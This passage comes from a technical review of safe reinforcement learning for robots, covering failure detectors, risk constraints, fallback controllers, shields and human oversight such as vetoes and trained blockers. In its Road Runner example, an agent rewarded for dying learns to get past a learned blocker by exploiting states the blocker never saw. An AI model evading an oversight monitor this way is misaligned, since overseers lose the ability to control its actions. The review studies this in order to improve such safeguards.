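The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 successes that the team might have recorded. An unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low, and about one set in seven will give a true false-alarm rate above 10%. The guarantee also doesn't cover missed violations, since an alarm that never goes off would satisfy it.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal calibration to robots that learned by copying human demonstrations. Its system, FAIL-Detect, scores how unusual the robot's situation is compared with the demonstrations. The alarm threshold changes during an attempt, because a score that is normal while the robot reaches for an object may be abnormal while the robot lifts it. FAIL-Detect calculates the average score at each moment from one group of successful attempts, then uses a second group to set how far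 above that average the score may rise before the alarm is triggered.

With $\alpha = 0.05$, FAIL-Detect reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rates for failures and successes) of about 76% in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. These figures use whichever score worked best in each test, so a team that must choose a score in advance should expect lower accuracy. The simulated tasks had about 750 to 990 successes for calibration with one type of policy, but the real tasks had at most 30. With so few, changing $\alpha$ made little difference because the threshold often stayed at the same recorded peak.

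Xu and colleagues then changed the conditions, for example by crumpling the towel and putting a spatula next to it. On the real robot, thresholds set under familiar conditions sometimes flagged nearly every successful attempt, apparently because the successes had become slower and jerkier. Thresholds calibrated on successes in the new conditions worked better, but the robot has to succeed in those conditions first.

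### When the learner changes

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that worn hardware and drifting sensors also invalidate a conformal guarantee. The problem is more basic in reinforcement learning, because training changes the policy on purpose. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) points out that every policy update violates exchangeability. It compensates by adding a margin to the old limit, large enough to cover the shift the update can cause. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) does the same for a score threshold. The margin requires a bound on how much a policy update can change the scores, which is hard to find for a neural network that acts on camera images.

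Another approach is to keep adjusting the threshold. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, update it only after successful attempts, the only ones in which an alarm is false:

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + \eta\,(\text{alarm} - \alpha)$$

Here $\tau$ is the threshold, and "alarm" is 1 if the attempt triggered one and 0 if not. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.05 and a target $\alpha$ of 0.1, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and each success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. Over $N$ successes, the false-alarm rate is within $21/N$ of the target, however the policy changes. This bound is about 2 percentage points after 1,000 successes but 21 after 100, so it is too loose to be useful early in training.

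Moving the threshold can't repair a detector that no longer ranks failures above successes. On recordings of real robot arms, Jadhav and colleagues measured how often a failed attempt had a higher peak score than a successful one. Guessing would give 50%. A fixed monitor reached 62% on its original task and 54% after a switch to another task and policy version. Refitting the last layer of the monitor's network after each attempt raised this to 66%. Switching both task and policy is a larger change than a single training update, but thousands of updates may add up to as much.

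The monitor did not intervene in these recordings. If an alarm stops an attempt, nobody finds out whether the attempt would have succeeded, so nobody can tell whether the alarm was false. To update its threshold this way, a team needs another source of outcomes, such as a simulator or a few harmless attempts that it allows to continue after an alarm.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the only part of the change that the designers know exactly, which is how likely the safe and new policies are to take each action. The method starts with data from the safe policy. If the new policy is three times as likely to take a recorded action, the harm recorded after that action counts three times. Calibration then sets a ceiling on this ratio of probabilities, which limits how far the new policy may depart from the safe one. The method keeps the expected harm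 below the chosen limit even with a finite amount of data.

Even when the expected risk is within the limit, an unlucky calibration can let through a policy with too much risk. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, therefore cap the probability that the selected policy exceeds the risk limit. Their guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds only as the number of rounds grows without limit, and they assume a fallback policy with acceptable risk is already available. The two teams tested their methods on tasks such as medical question answering, where each decision stands alone. Long robot attempts are harder because the ratios multiply across actions. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each of 100 actions, that one attempt gets a weight of nearly 14,000.

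### Limits on average harm and on the chance of harm

When designers give the learner a limit instead of a price for harm, they have to decide what to limit. The usual choice in safe reinforcement learning is the average total cost of an attempt:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Suppose one policy causes one violation in every tenth attempt, and another causes ten violations in every hundredth attempt. Without discounting, both average 0.1 violations per attempt. The two policies do equal damage if each violation scratches a table, but the second is ten times safer if the first violation in an attempt breaks the only glass. Any limit on the average would still allow both policies or rule out both.

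A chance constraint limits the probability of exceeding the budget $d$:

$$P\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t c_t > d\Big) \le \delta$$

With $d = 0$, the constraint limits the probability of any violation. Learning under such a constraint looked much harder, because whether an attempt exceeds the budget depends on everything that happened during it. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) makes the problem manageable by treating the remaining budget as part of the state, much as an automaton stores whether the kettle is full. The probability of exceeding the budget can then be computed step by step, as in a safety critic. The method needs a budget above zero because it rounds costs up.

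They prove that, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples required is the sum of two parts, one for reward and one for safety:

$$N_{\text{reward}} = \frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}, \qquad N_{\text{safety}} = \frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)\rho^2}$$

They also prove that no method can do better in general. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss of reward, and $\rho$ is the safety margin below the permitted probability $\delta$. The reward part is the same as for ordinary reinforcement learning, so the chance constraint adds only the samples needed to check safety near the limit. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a margin of one percentage point, this still takes a million samples for every action in every state. The proof assumes that the learner can sample any action in any state on demand, which is possible in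 a simulator but not on a robot that could break something.

Lu and Yi tested the method on a simulated power grid with a battery, where the probability of too much overload had to stay below 15%. A limit on the average cost can also guarantee this if it is strict enough, because the probability that the cost exceeds $d$ is at most the average cost divided by $d$. With 5,000 samples per state and action, their method, which limits the probability directly, found the best policy in all 60 trials. The method with the average limit returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer, though with perfect knowledge of the grid it earned only 0.2% less reward than theirs. When the data cannot show that any policy is safe, Lu and Yi's algorithm returns "unresolved", and a team would have to keep its fallback in control.

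### What a test has to report

A detector's accuracy on recorded attempts does not show whether training with it will be safe. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared 15 combinations of monitor and test set. The usual measures of detection and timing gave a favourable verdict in 61 of 75 cases, yet none of the 15 combinations was shown to cost less than never intervening. A test of the whole system should report at least the following:

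- the number of violations over the whole of training, with the number of attempts or hours
- the handover rate, and how it changes as the learner improves
- the detection time, together with the shares of failures caught and successes interrupted
- the time the system takes to return to safety
- the final policy's task success, with the fallback switched on and off
- all of these again under changed conditions

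Evaluations can easily omit violations early in training. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, study learners that raise the penalty for harm only after exceeding an average limit. This delay makes them swing between too much harm and too much caution, which an average over the end of training can hide. Belouadah and colleagues therefore measure how often a learner exceeds the limit and how many rounds of training it needs to get back below it. For their own method on a simulated walking robot called Humanoid, recovery took 2.3 rounds on average where the cost changed slowly with the policy and 6.2 where it changed steeply. But they count violations only after the first 30% of training, which omits the period when an untrained learner is most dangerous. They also count a round as safe if its average cost is within the limit, even if it contains many violations.

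Detection time is misleading on its own. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that a detector can get a low detection time by raising an alarm immediately on every attempt, or by raising alarms on very few attempts. The paper ranks only detectors that judge at least 40% of failures and 40% of successes correctly. It is more useful to compare detection time with the last moment at which intervention could help. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues looked for that moment by restoring saved states of failed simulations and trying different responses from each. Only 14 of 66 failures had a saved state from which the policy, left alone, had a good chance of recovering. A short scripted recovery movement increased this to 33, and the last chance to recover typically came at step 64 of 220. The monitor that checked for a motionless hand raised its alarms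 at step 133 on average.

The length of an attempt can also reveal whether it failed. All the failures in that study ran until time was up, so a detector that only counted steps separated them perfectly from successes. When the comparison used only the early part of each attempt, the motionless-hand monitor's chance of ranking a failure above a success fell from 98% to 64%.

Testing only the final policy can reverse the ranking of two methods by leaving out the harm done during training. On Shithil and Liu's real arm, the unprotected learner caused 60% more unsafe events during training than the learner with the older critic, but ended with a slightly higher success rate. A short final test also provides little information about rare harm, because a policy that completes 50 attempts without a violation could still cause one in nearly 6% of attempts.

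## Choosing an automatic fallback

An alarm prevents harm only if whatever takes over can still avert it. Every fallback must therefore work from the states in which the detector will call it, which are unusual. Suppose a backup controller succeeds from 99.5% of ordinary states but only 40% of states near the edge of a table, and 1% of states are near the edge. Testing it from randomly chosen states would give a success rate of 98.9%, but the detector calls it only near the edge, where it fails from 60% of states.

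A more informative test starts the fallback from states that triggered the alarm. It can reveal weaknesses like that of *Recovery RL*'s recovery policy, which was already in control when 95% of the violations in Object Extraction occurred. The team has to repeat the test during training, because a learner that becomes faster or takes more risks reaches dangerous states that earlier tests didn't cover.

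### When a halt is unsafe

The simplest fallback is to stop moving. This works if the system can stop in time and if standing still is safe. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. Braking alone cannot prevent it from hitting an obstacle 15 metres away, though steering might. Even a car that stops in time could be hit from behind if it is standing in a motorway lane.

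When a robot is holding a load, the outcome depends on how it stops. Cutting the power may open the gripper or let the arm sink. Locking the joints keeps the grip, but the jolt can spill a full pan. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people and institutions halt machines, describes the same problem with escalators. An emergency stop takes effect immediately and can injure riders, so some escalators also have a "glide stop" for non-emergencies, which stops them within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). A robot could likewise slow down, lower its load and only then let go, if the alarm comes early enough.

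Stopping is not a safe fallback for every system. A drone without power falls, and Kiemel and colleagues found that a moving obstacle can still hit a robot arm after it has stopped.

### Ending the attempt and resetting

If something can put the system back in its starting state, the fallback can simply end the attempt. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, use such resets mainly to speed up learning. An expert passes through only a small part of the state space, so a learner that has wandered far from it is probably wasting its time. Their method learns where to stop from recordings of the expert's states, such as videos, and does not need the expert's actions:

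1. Record the expert doing the task $n$ times.
2. For each state, calculate the share of recordings in which the expert visits it.
3. Remove the least visited states, as long as their shares add up to no more than a chosen allowance $\xi$.
4. Train the learner with any standard algorithm, and end the attempt with no further reward whenever it enters a removed state.

The removed states may include some that the expert occasionally needs. If the shares are exact, the expert enters a removed state in at most a fraction $\xi$ of attempts. With rewards between 0 and 1 and attempts of $H$ steps, it can lose at most $H$ each time, so the best policy that avoids the removed states satisfies

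$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{best remaining policy}) \le \xi H$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward of an attempt. For $\xi = 0.01$ and $H = 100$, the loss is at most 1 out of a possible 100. In exchange, the learner has fewer states to explore, and the worst-case cost of exploration typically grows with the square of their number.

Ainsworth and colleagues tested this on a version of Frozen Lake, a grid game with holes in the ice. In this version, a move to the left takes the player left, up or down with equal probability, and a player who falls into a hole has a 1% chance of escaping at each step. Ending attempts early made learning up to ten times faster and reduced the final reward only slightly. A policy trained this way also works in the full environment, so a team can lift the restriction later and continue training.

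The theory is much weaker when the shares come from a limited number of recordings. For a map with 64 states, the bound requires about 1.5 million recordings to limit the extra loss to $0.1H$ with 95% confidence. In practice, though, performance depended little on the number of recordings. The more serious limitation for safety is that the learner is stopped only after it enters the removed state, when it may already have caused lasting harm. The penalty also requires that rewards are never negative, because otherwise a learner could gain by getting itself stopped.

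Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train a second policy to reset the environment. After the task policy attempts the task, the reset policy tries to return everything to the starting state and is rewarded separately for this. The reset policy's value estimates also serve as the risk detector. If the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value of a proposed action is the probability that a reset will succeed after it. When this value is below a threshold, the program blocks the action and the reset policy takes over. Because the check comes before the action, the reset policy starts from a state reached by an action that passed the check.

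The reset policy also has to learn, so it sometimes fails. After $N$ failed attempts, the program treats the state as irreversible and calls for an outside reset, usually by a person. A larger $N$ avoids some of these calls, but a robot that really is stuck learns nothing during the extra attempts. Value estimates are also unreliable in unfamiliar states, so Eysenbach and colleagues train several value networks. A pessimistic rule blocks an action if any network's estimate is below the threshold, and an optimistic rule blocks it only if all the estimates are.

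In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut outside resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. A simulated robot arm pushing a puck reached the same reward as a learner that was reset after every attempt. It needed half as many outside resets but learned somewhat more slowly. A simulated running robot near a cliff needed about a tenth as many outside resets and ended with a substantially higher reward, because it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

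Resetting helped even in a task where nothing could go wrong, in which a robot had to swing a ball into a cup. Without resets, the learner kept the ball in the cup after catching it, so it never learned to catch a ball hanging below. With a reset policy that tipped the ball out each time, the learner mastered the task.

This method treats an action as safe if the robot can undo it, so it sets no limit on how often a warehouse robot can bump a shelf. It also assumes that the robot can return from at least one of the states with the highest reward. Cutting wood or gluing parts together violates this assumption, and the reset policy would block the step that completes the task.

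### A library of rescue controllers

Designers often know how to rescue a system without knowing how to do the task well, just as a parent who can't ride a bicycle can still catch a child falling off one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) describes a program called CISR that chooses among several such rescues while the learner trains. Each rescue has a set of trigger states and a controller that moves the learner from those states to a safe one.

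The trigger states must surround the harmful ones completely, so that no action can take the learner from a state outside the trigger set straight into harm:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = 0 \quad \text{for every action } a,\ \text{harmful } s' \text{ and non-trigger } s$$

If this holds and the rescue always works, even an untrained learner causes no violations. Designers only need to know how the system behaves near the danger. CISR also limits how often the learner may trigger a rescue, because a policy that relies on rescues would fail once they are removed.

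The choice of rescue affects what the learner can explore. Turchetta and colleagues used a harder version of Frozen Lake, in which the learner had to work from a picture of the whole map and one move in five went sideways. A hard reset sent the learner back to the start whenever it came next to a lake. Under this rule alone, it never explored far enough to find the goal. A soft reset moved it back one step, which let it find the goal safely. Progress then stalled because mistakes on the real lake are not undone. Without rescues, the learner fell in thousands of times.

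CISR finds a good sequence of rescues by training one learner after another and adjusting its rules for switching between rescues. A plan with a single switch has only four settings: the two rescues, and the levels of reward and rescue use that trigger the switch. After 30 learners on Frozen Lake, the resulting plan used soft resets first and hard resets later. It produced better final policies than any single rescue or no rescue.

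The second test was Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land on a flat pad surrounded by rough ground that it cannot sense. Each rescue method defines a funnel-shaped region above the pad and moves the craft back inside whenever it leaves. It also activates when the craft is tilting or descending too fast over the pad. The table gives averages for ten learners, and the last two columns show how the final policy flies without rescues.

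| Rescue during training | Failures during training | Final success rate | Final failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,228.8 | 90.1% | 7.9% |
| Narrow funnel | 1.0 | 72.4% | 30.0% |
| Wide funnel | 3.4 | 81.4% | 17.6% |
| Narrow, then wide (CISR) | 1.6 | 88.4% | 10.5% |

CISR reduced failures during training by a factor of nearly 800, while final success fell by less than two percentage points. The few remaining failures happened because the funnels did not surround the danger perfectly. With the same plan, learners with noisy sensors failed about 3 times during training instead of 1,652. A team could therefore develop a plan on one kind of robot and reuse it on similar ones.

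But both funnels rescue the simulated craft by setting its velocity to zero, which no real spacecraft can do at will. A physical version needs a mechanism, such as a tether, that can carry out the rescue from every state that triggers it. The final policy also still crashed in about one in ten landings without the rescues.

### A hand-designed controller with a recovery check

Control engineers can often design a simple controller that holds a system steady near a point of balance, such as a pole standing upright. They can also calculate a region around that point, called an invariant set, that the system will never leave while this controller is in charge. Confining the learner to that region would be safe but would leave it little room to explore. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a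 shield that lets the learner leave the region as long as the controller can bring it back.

A state is recoverable if the learner can take its proposed action and the backup controller can then return the system to the invariant set within $N$ steps, without a violation on the way. If $x_0$ is the present state and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the states that follow, the conditions are

$$x_0, \dots, x_N \in X_{\text{safe}} \quad \text{and} \quad x_t \in X_{\text{inv}} \text{ for some } t \le N$$

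where $X_{\text{safe}}$ is the set of states without a violation and $X_{\text{inv}}$ is the invariant set. Kiemel and colleagues' check lacked the second condition, so an escape route could pass it and still end in a position with no way out.

The shield has to learn how the system moves, so it uses Gaussian processes, models that predict the next state with a margin of uncertainty. The margin covers random disturbances and is wider where data are scarce. The program carries this margin forward step by step, so each predicted state becomes an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with a chosen probability. The learner may act only if every ellipsoid lies inside the safe set and the last one lies inside the invariant set.

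Calculating ellipsoids avoids simulating large numbers of random futures. To show with 99% confidence that an action's risk is below 1 in 10,000, a program would need about 46,000 simulated futures without a violation. The ellipsoid method is faster than simulation but would still be too slow to catch a real falling pole. With 1,000 data points on Cart-Pole, it took 0.7 seconds to choose an action for $N = 5$ and 6.5 seconds for $N = 100$, while simulating 5,000 futures took 6.9 and 116 seconds.

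Goodall tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. By the end of training, the shield allowed no violations on any task. Among equally safe methods, it earned the highest reward, or tied for it, on seven tasks. The algorithm begins by collecting random experience, and some violations occurred early in training, before the models were accurate. On some tasks, the learned policy was still unsafe without the shield, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

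The shielded learner earned much less reward when the task required moving away from the point of balance. In a version of Cart-Pole that rewards moving the cart at a set speed, it scored 31. Two methods that limit harm only on average scored 152 and 171, but violated the constraint in about 2% and 19% of attempts. On Hopper, a one-legged robot that should hop forward, the shield overrode the learner at every step, and the robot scored exactly 1,000, the full bonus for not falling over in 1,000 steps. The invariant set was too small for hopping, and engineers do not yet have a good way to calculate larger ones for robots that make and break contact with the ground.

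The guarantee also assumes that the predictions follow a normal distribution, which makes them ellipsoids. In the basic obstacle-avoidance task, the predictions failed a statistical test for normality at every step from 12 to 20. The deviations were small, but a limit of 1 in 10,000 depends on the extreme tails of the distribution, where small deviations matter most.

### A learned backup policy and a risk budget

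When nobody can design a backup controller, the system has to learn one. SEVI learns its recovery policy by imitating people as they steer away from near-failures. RECREG, built by Goodall and Belardinelli, trains its backup policy with reinforcement learning to minimize the probability of violations. It also converts a limit on total risk into limits for individual steps.

If the designers accept a 1% chance of a violation in an attempt of 100 steps, each step can have a budget of 0.01%. The shield allows the learner's action only if the backup policy, taking over right after it, would have less than a 0.01% chance of ever causing a violation. In general, the limits $\epsilon_t$ for the steps must add up to no more than the total $\epsilon$:

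$$\sum_t \epsilon_t \le \epsilon$$

RECREG proves that the total risk then stays within $\epsilon$ if the backup policy's own risk at the start is below $\epsilon$ and the shield checks each action correctly. Each approved action has a risk limit that covers everything that can go wrong while the backup policy stays in control, and therefore everything until the shield approves another action, which has its own limit. These limits add up to at most $\epsilon$. This argument does not depend on the learner's policy, so it holds even for an untrained one. The backup policy does not have to be optimal, but a better one gives the learner more freedom.

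The published proof does not cover the case where the backup policy has to act before the shield has approved any action. No step's limit then includes the backup policy's risk. If that risk is 0.9% and the shield then approves 99 actions at 0.01% each, the total could reach almost 1.9%, although the designers set a limit of 1%. A team can correct for this by subtracting the backup policy's initial risk from the total allowed risk before dividing the rest among the steps.

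Equal shares set a strict limit on each step. In the earlier example of the object on a table, even pulling the object away from the edge in cell 2 had a risk of about 1%, a hundred times the limit of 0.01%, so the shield would block every move the learner proposed there. Shares also go unused on steps where the backup policy acts. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest keeping a running balance instead. After each step, the program subtracts only the risk of a violation at that step and adjusts the balance to reflect that none occurred. Subtracting all future risk each time would count the same danger repeatedly.

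An attempt with no fixed end needs limits that shrink at each step, for example $\epsilon_t = 6\epsilon / (\pi^2 (t+1)^2)$. With a total of 1%, the first step gets 0.61%, the tenth 0.006% and the hundredth 0.00006%. The learner would have less freedom as the attempt went on.

### Why the guarantee needs known dynamics

The theorem assumes that the shield can identify which actions meet the limit. RECREG has three modes, which differ in how much the designers know beforehand.

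In the exact mode, the probability of every next state after every action is known, and only the rewards are unknown. The program can calculate the safest backup policy and the risk of each action before training begins, so the guarantee holds from the first step.

In the model-based mode, the program estimates these probabilities by counting past outcomes. It also assumes that the danger of any action that is too risky will become apparent within a known number of steps, as when a car that has passed its last chance to brake soon hits the obstacle. The guarantee holds only after the learner has tried every action in every state often enough. One test task has 400 states, a four-step look-ahead and a total risk of 5% over 400 steps, or 0.0125% per step. For this task, the theorem requires about 400 billion trials of each action in each state, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. Some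 of those actions lead straight into lava, so the learner cannot collect all the data safely.

In the model-free mode, the program learns the risk of each action directly, much as a safety critic does. For this mode, the proof shows only that the estimates eventually become correct if the learner keeps trying every action. Before any training, the backup policy's estimates of harm are all zero, so they give it no basis for choosing one action over another, which is the Heaven or Hell problem again.

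Goodall and Belardinelli tested the three modes on small tasks. In the streaming task, a buffer of data must never run empty. The bridge task has a slippery path past lava, and the coloured grid task has a rule with a ten-step deadline. In Pacman, the player has to fetch food without meeting a ghost. Each table cell gives the share of safe attempts and, after a slash, the average reward.

| Task | Required safety | Exact | Model-based | Model-free |
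|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming | 96% | 95.1% / −21.4 | 98.5% / −22.9 | 96.1% / −21.7 |
| Bridge | 95% | 100% / 1.00 | 99.8% / 1.00 | 99.8% / 1.00 |
| Coloured grid | 99% | 99.7% / 26.3 | 99.6% / 23.2 | 97.9% / 26.5 |
| Pacman | 99% | 99.7% / 1.00 | 98.4% / 0.06 | 89.4% / 0.91 |

The exact mode met the requirement in every task, allowing for sampling error in the streaming task. Lack of prior knowledge hurt performance in Pacman, which has 8,124 states. The model-based learner was nearly safe enough but hardly ever reached the food, while the model-free learner usually reached it but met the ghost in about one attempt in ten. These figures cover only the last 100 training attempts, so they exclude the early period in which the two learning modes have no guarantee.

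A version with neural networks takes camera images as input and tests each action on 512 imagined futures. Compared with the same learner without a shield, its violation rate in three simulated driving and navigation tasks was 9 to 23 times lower, but its reward was 22% to 62% lower. In Seaquest, under the rule that gives the submarine 30 steps to surface, the shield reduced the violation rate by a factor of seven, and the reward was slightly higher. Training took about twice as long.

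The theorem gives no protection in these larger tests. They allowed a 1% risk at every step, and a game of Seaquest can last 27,000 steps, so the limits add up to far more than 100%. Keeping the total at 1% would require a limit of about 0.00004% per step, but with 512 imagined futures, the smallest nonzero risk the program can measure is 0.2%.

### Comparing the fallbacks

Designers can also use fallbacks in sequence. In Eysenbach and colleagues' method, the agent tries a reset policy first and calls for outside help if that fails. The table compares each fallback separately.

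| Fallback | Knowledge needed | When it fails | Exploration lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Stopping distance, and proof that standing still is safe | Moving obstacles, unstable systems, loads in motion | The rest of the attempt, unless something restarts it |
| Reset outside the expert's usual states | Recordings of an expert, and a working reset | The harm comes before the reset or outlasts it | States the expert rarely visits, including any better routes through them |
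| Learned reset policy | A reward for returning to the start, and occasional outside resets | Early in training, and for harm that leaves the state reversible | Anything the reset policy cannot yet undo |
| Library of rescue controllers | Rescues that work, and trigger states that surround the danger | Gaps between trigger states, or rescues that are physically impossible | States beyond the triggers, and sometimes the goal itself |
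| Hand-designed controller with a Gaussian-process check | A point of balance, a controller and its invariant set | Before the model is accurate, or when its uncertainty is wrong | States from which the controller cannot return, which on Hopper meant all hopping |
| Learned backup policy, known dynamics | The probability of every next state | When the real system differs from the model | Actions above the limit for the step |
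| Learned backup policy, unknown dynamics | A violation signal and a great deal of data | Early in training, and in rarely visited states | Harmless actions whose risk the program overestimates |

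## Asking a human teacher

An automatic fallback can handle only the situations its designers prepared for, while a person can recognise dangers that nobody wrote down and pick up an object that the robot cannot reach. But people are slow and expensive and make mistakes, so designers have to decide what to ask them for and how often.

A teacher can help in five ways, which differ mainly in how soon the answer has to arrive.

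| Help | What the person does | When the answer has to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Blocks a proposed action, and a safe one replaces it | Before the action takes effect |
| Demonstrated action | Chooses the action for the present state | Before the learner has to act |
| Period of control | Steers the system for a while | While steering can still help, and then continuously |
| Label | Judges a recorded state or action | Any time before the next round of training |
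| Reset | Puts the system back in a starting state | Any time, if waiting is harmless |

A person who vetoes an agent's actions must respond quickly but needs little skill. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that the person only has to see that a catastrophe is imminent and know an action that averts it. This works for harms that can still be avoided at the last moment. In the video game Pong, a paddle can turn back just before it enters a forbidden part of the screen, but a last-moment veto may come too late to save a point, because the mistake that loses it may have happened hundreds of frames earlier.

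Slow tasks, such as fitting a part into a slot, leave time for any of the five. Fast tasks may rule out the first three. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system in which a person corrects a real robot while it learns. For one task, whipping a single block out of a Jenga tower, Luo, Xu and colleagues judged live correction impractical and recorded 30 demonstrations beforehand instead. Labels and resets suit fast tasks better because they can come afterwards. Saunders and colleagues also suggest having a program block any action it flags as risky and letting a person judge it later, though the system then needs a safe way to wait.

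### A person blocks, then a classifier takes over

Saunders and colleagues wanted agents to learn three Atari games without a single catastrophe. Their procedure had three stages:

1. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person blocked it, and the agent received a penalty.
2. The researchers trained a neural network, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They set its threshold low enough to avoid missing catastrophes, at the price of some false alarms.
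3. The blocker replaced the person, and the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | One death per 10,000 frames, compared with one per 200 without oversight |

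The Pong blocker also worked for agents it had not been trained on, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. But it had to stay in place permanently. Agents that received penalties but were never blocked kept causing catastrophes in all three games. In Pong, a trained agent's probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues had described.

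In Road Runner, an agent that dies at the right moment repeats the first level, where it scores more than on the second, so the reward encouraged the agent to get past the blocker. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual way of dying to repeat the level. After 16 million frames, the agent discovered that it could wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, which looked unlike the blocker's training examples. The death rate then rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. A blocker therefore needs new human labels whenever the learner's behaviour changes, especially if harmful actions can increase the reward.

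The cost in human time is

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations the person has to view for each such example. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours. The untrained agent kept $\rho$ low by attempting catastrophes constantly. Once it had learned to avoid them, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Had the agent been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which agents may need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year of watching.

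They suggest that the person could take breaks while the agent is far from danger. A program would then have to decide when to call the person back, and it would have to do so without missing any new kind of catastrophe.

### Calling for a reset

In PAINT (proactive agent interventions), a method by Xie and colleagues, the learner calls a person when it seems to be stuck. A classifier estimates the probability $\hat R(s)$ that state $s$ is reversible. When $\hat R(s)$ falls below 0.5, the learner requests a reset. The person resets the system, labels some of the states visited since the last reset, and then leaves.

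The same classifier teaches the learner to stay out of irreversible states. The target for the estimated return of an action becomes

$$y = \hat R(s')\,\big[r + \gamma Q(s',a')\big] + \big(1-\hat R(s')\big)\,\frac{R_{\min}-\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, $R_{\min}$ is the smallest possible reward, and $\epsilon$ is a small extra penalty. The last fraction is the return from earning slightly less than the minimum reward forever, so getting stuck is worse than anything else that can happen. For states that already have a label, the program uses the label in place of $\hat R$.

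Once a run enters an irreversible state, every later state until the reset is irreversible too. The person can therefore label the whole run by using a binary search to find the step where it went wrong. Suppose an object falls off the table at step 70,000 of a 100,000-step run. The person first looks at step 50,000 and sees the object on the table, so every step up to that point was reversible. At step 75,000 the object is on the floor, so it fell between the two. Each answer halves the remaining stretch, and 17 answers are enough for the whole run because $2^{17}$ (131,072) exceeds 100,000.

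Xie and colleagues tested PAINT on four simulated tasks. In the first, the learner crosses a maze with trenches it cannot climb out of. In the next two, a robot moves a mug around a table or inserts a peg, and in both it can drop the object out of reach. In the fourth, a running robot can end up on its back. The results are averages over five training runs.

| Task | Labels | Resets requested |
|---|---|---|
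| Maze | 3,260 for 200,000 states | none (resets came every 500 steps) |
| Mug on a table | 1,021 | 80 |
| Peg insertion | 2,083 | 124 |
| Running robot | 8,748, compared with 3 million for a method that labels every state | about 750 |

In the maze, this is about eight labels per attempt instead of 500. In the two tasks with objects, the learner needed roughly one reset for every 25,000 steps, and it requested them less often as training progressed. Earlier methods, including Eysenbach and colleagues' learned reset policy, needed up to 15 times as many resets. On the running robot, PAINT needed about as many resets as a version that received a signal at every step indicating whether the robot had flipped over.

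In the maze, the learner moved at random for the rest of an attempt once the classifier labelled it as stuck. The random movement gave the classifier more varied examples of irreversible states, and learning was slower without it. Moving at random would be a poor choice for a real robot arm wedged against a shelf.

PAINT can fail when irreversible states first appear late in training. Its classifier has by then seen almost only reversible states, so it may label an irreversible one as reversible. If it does, the learner keeps practising uselessly without asking for help. Xie and colleagues also consider the thousands of labels the method needs too many, and they did not test it on a real robot.

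With binary search, one wrong answer can also mislabel many steps. If the person in the example wrongly judges step 50,000 to be irreversible, the search continues in the first half, and even if every later answer is correct, nearly 20,000 harmless steps end up labelled as irreversible. Xie and colleagues prove a bound on how much classifier errors can reduce the return, but it is loose. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 in the estimate $\hat R$ gives a bound of about 200, although no policy can earn a return above 100.

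The request also comes after the learner has entered the trap. If a reset cannot undo the harm, the only protection is the penalty, which the learner has to learn from earlier accidents.

### Asking within a budget

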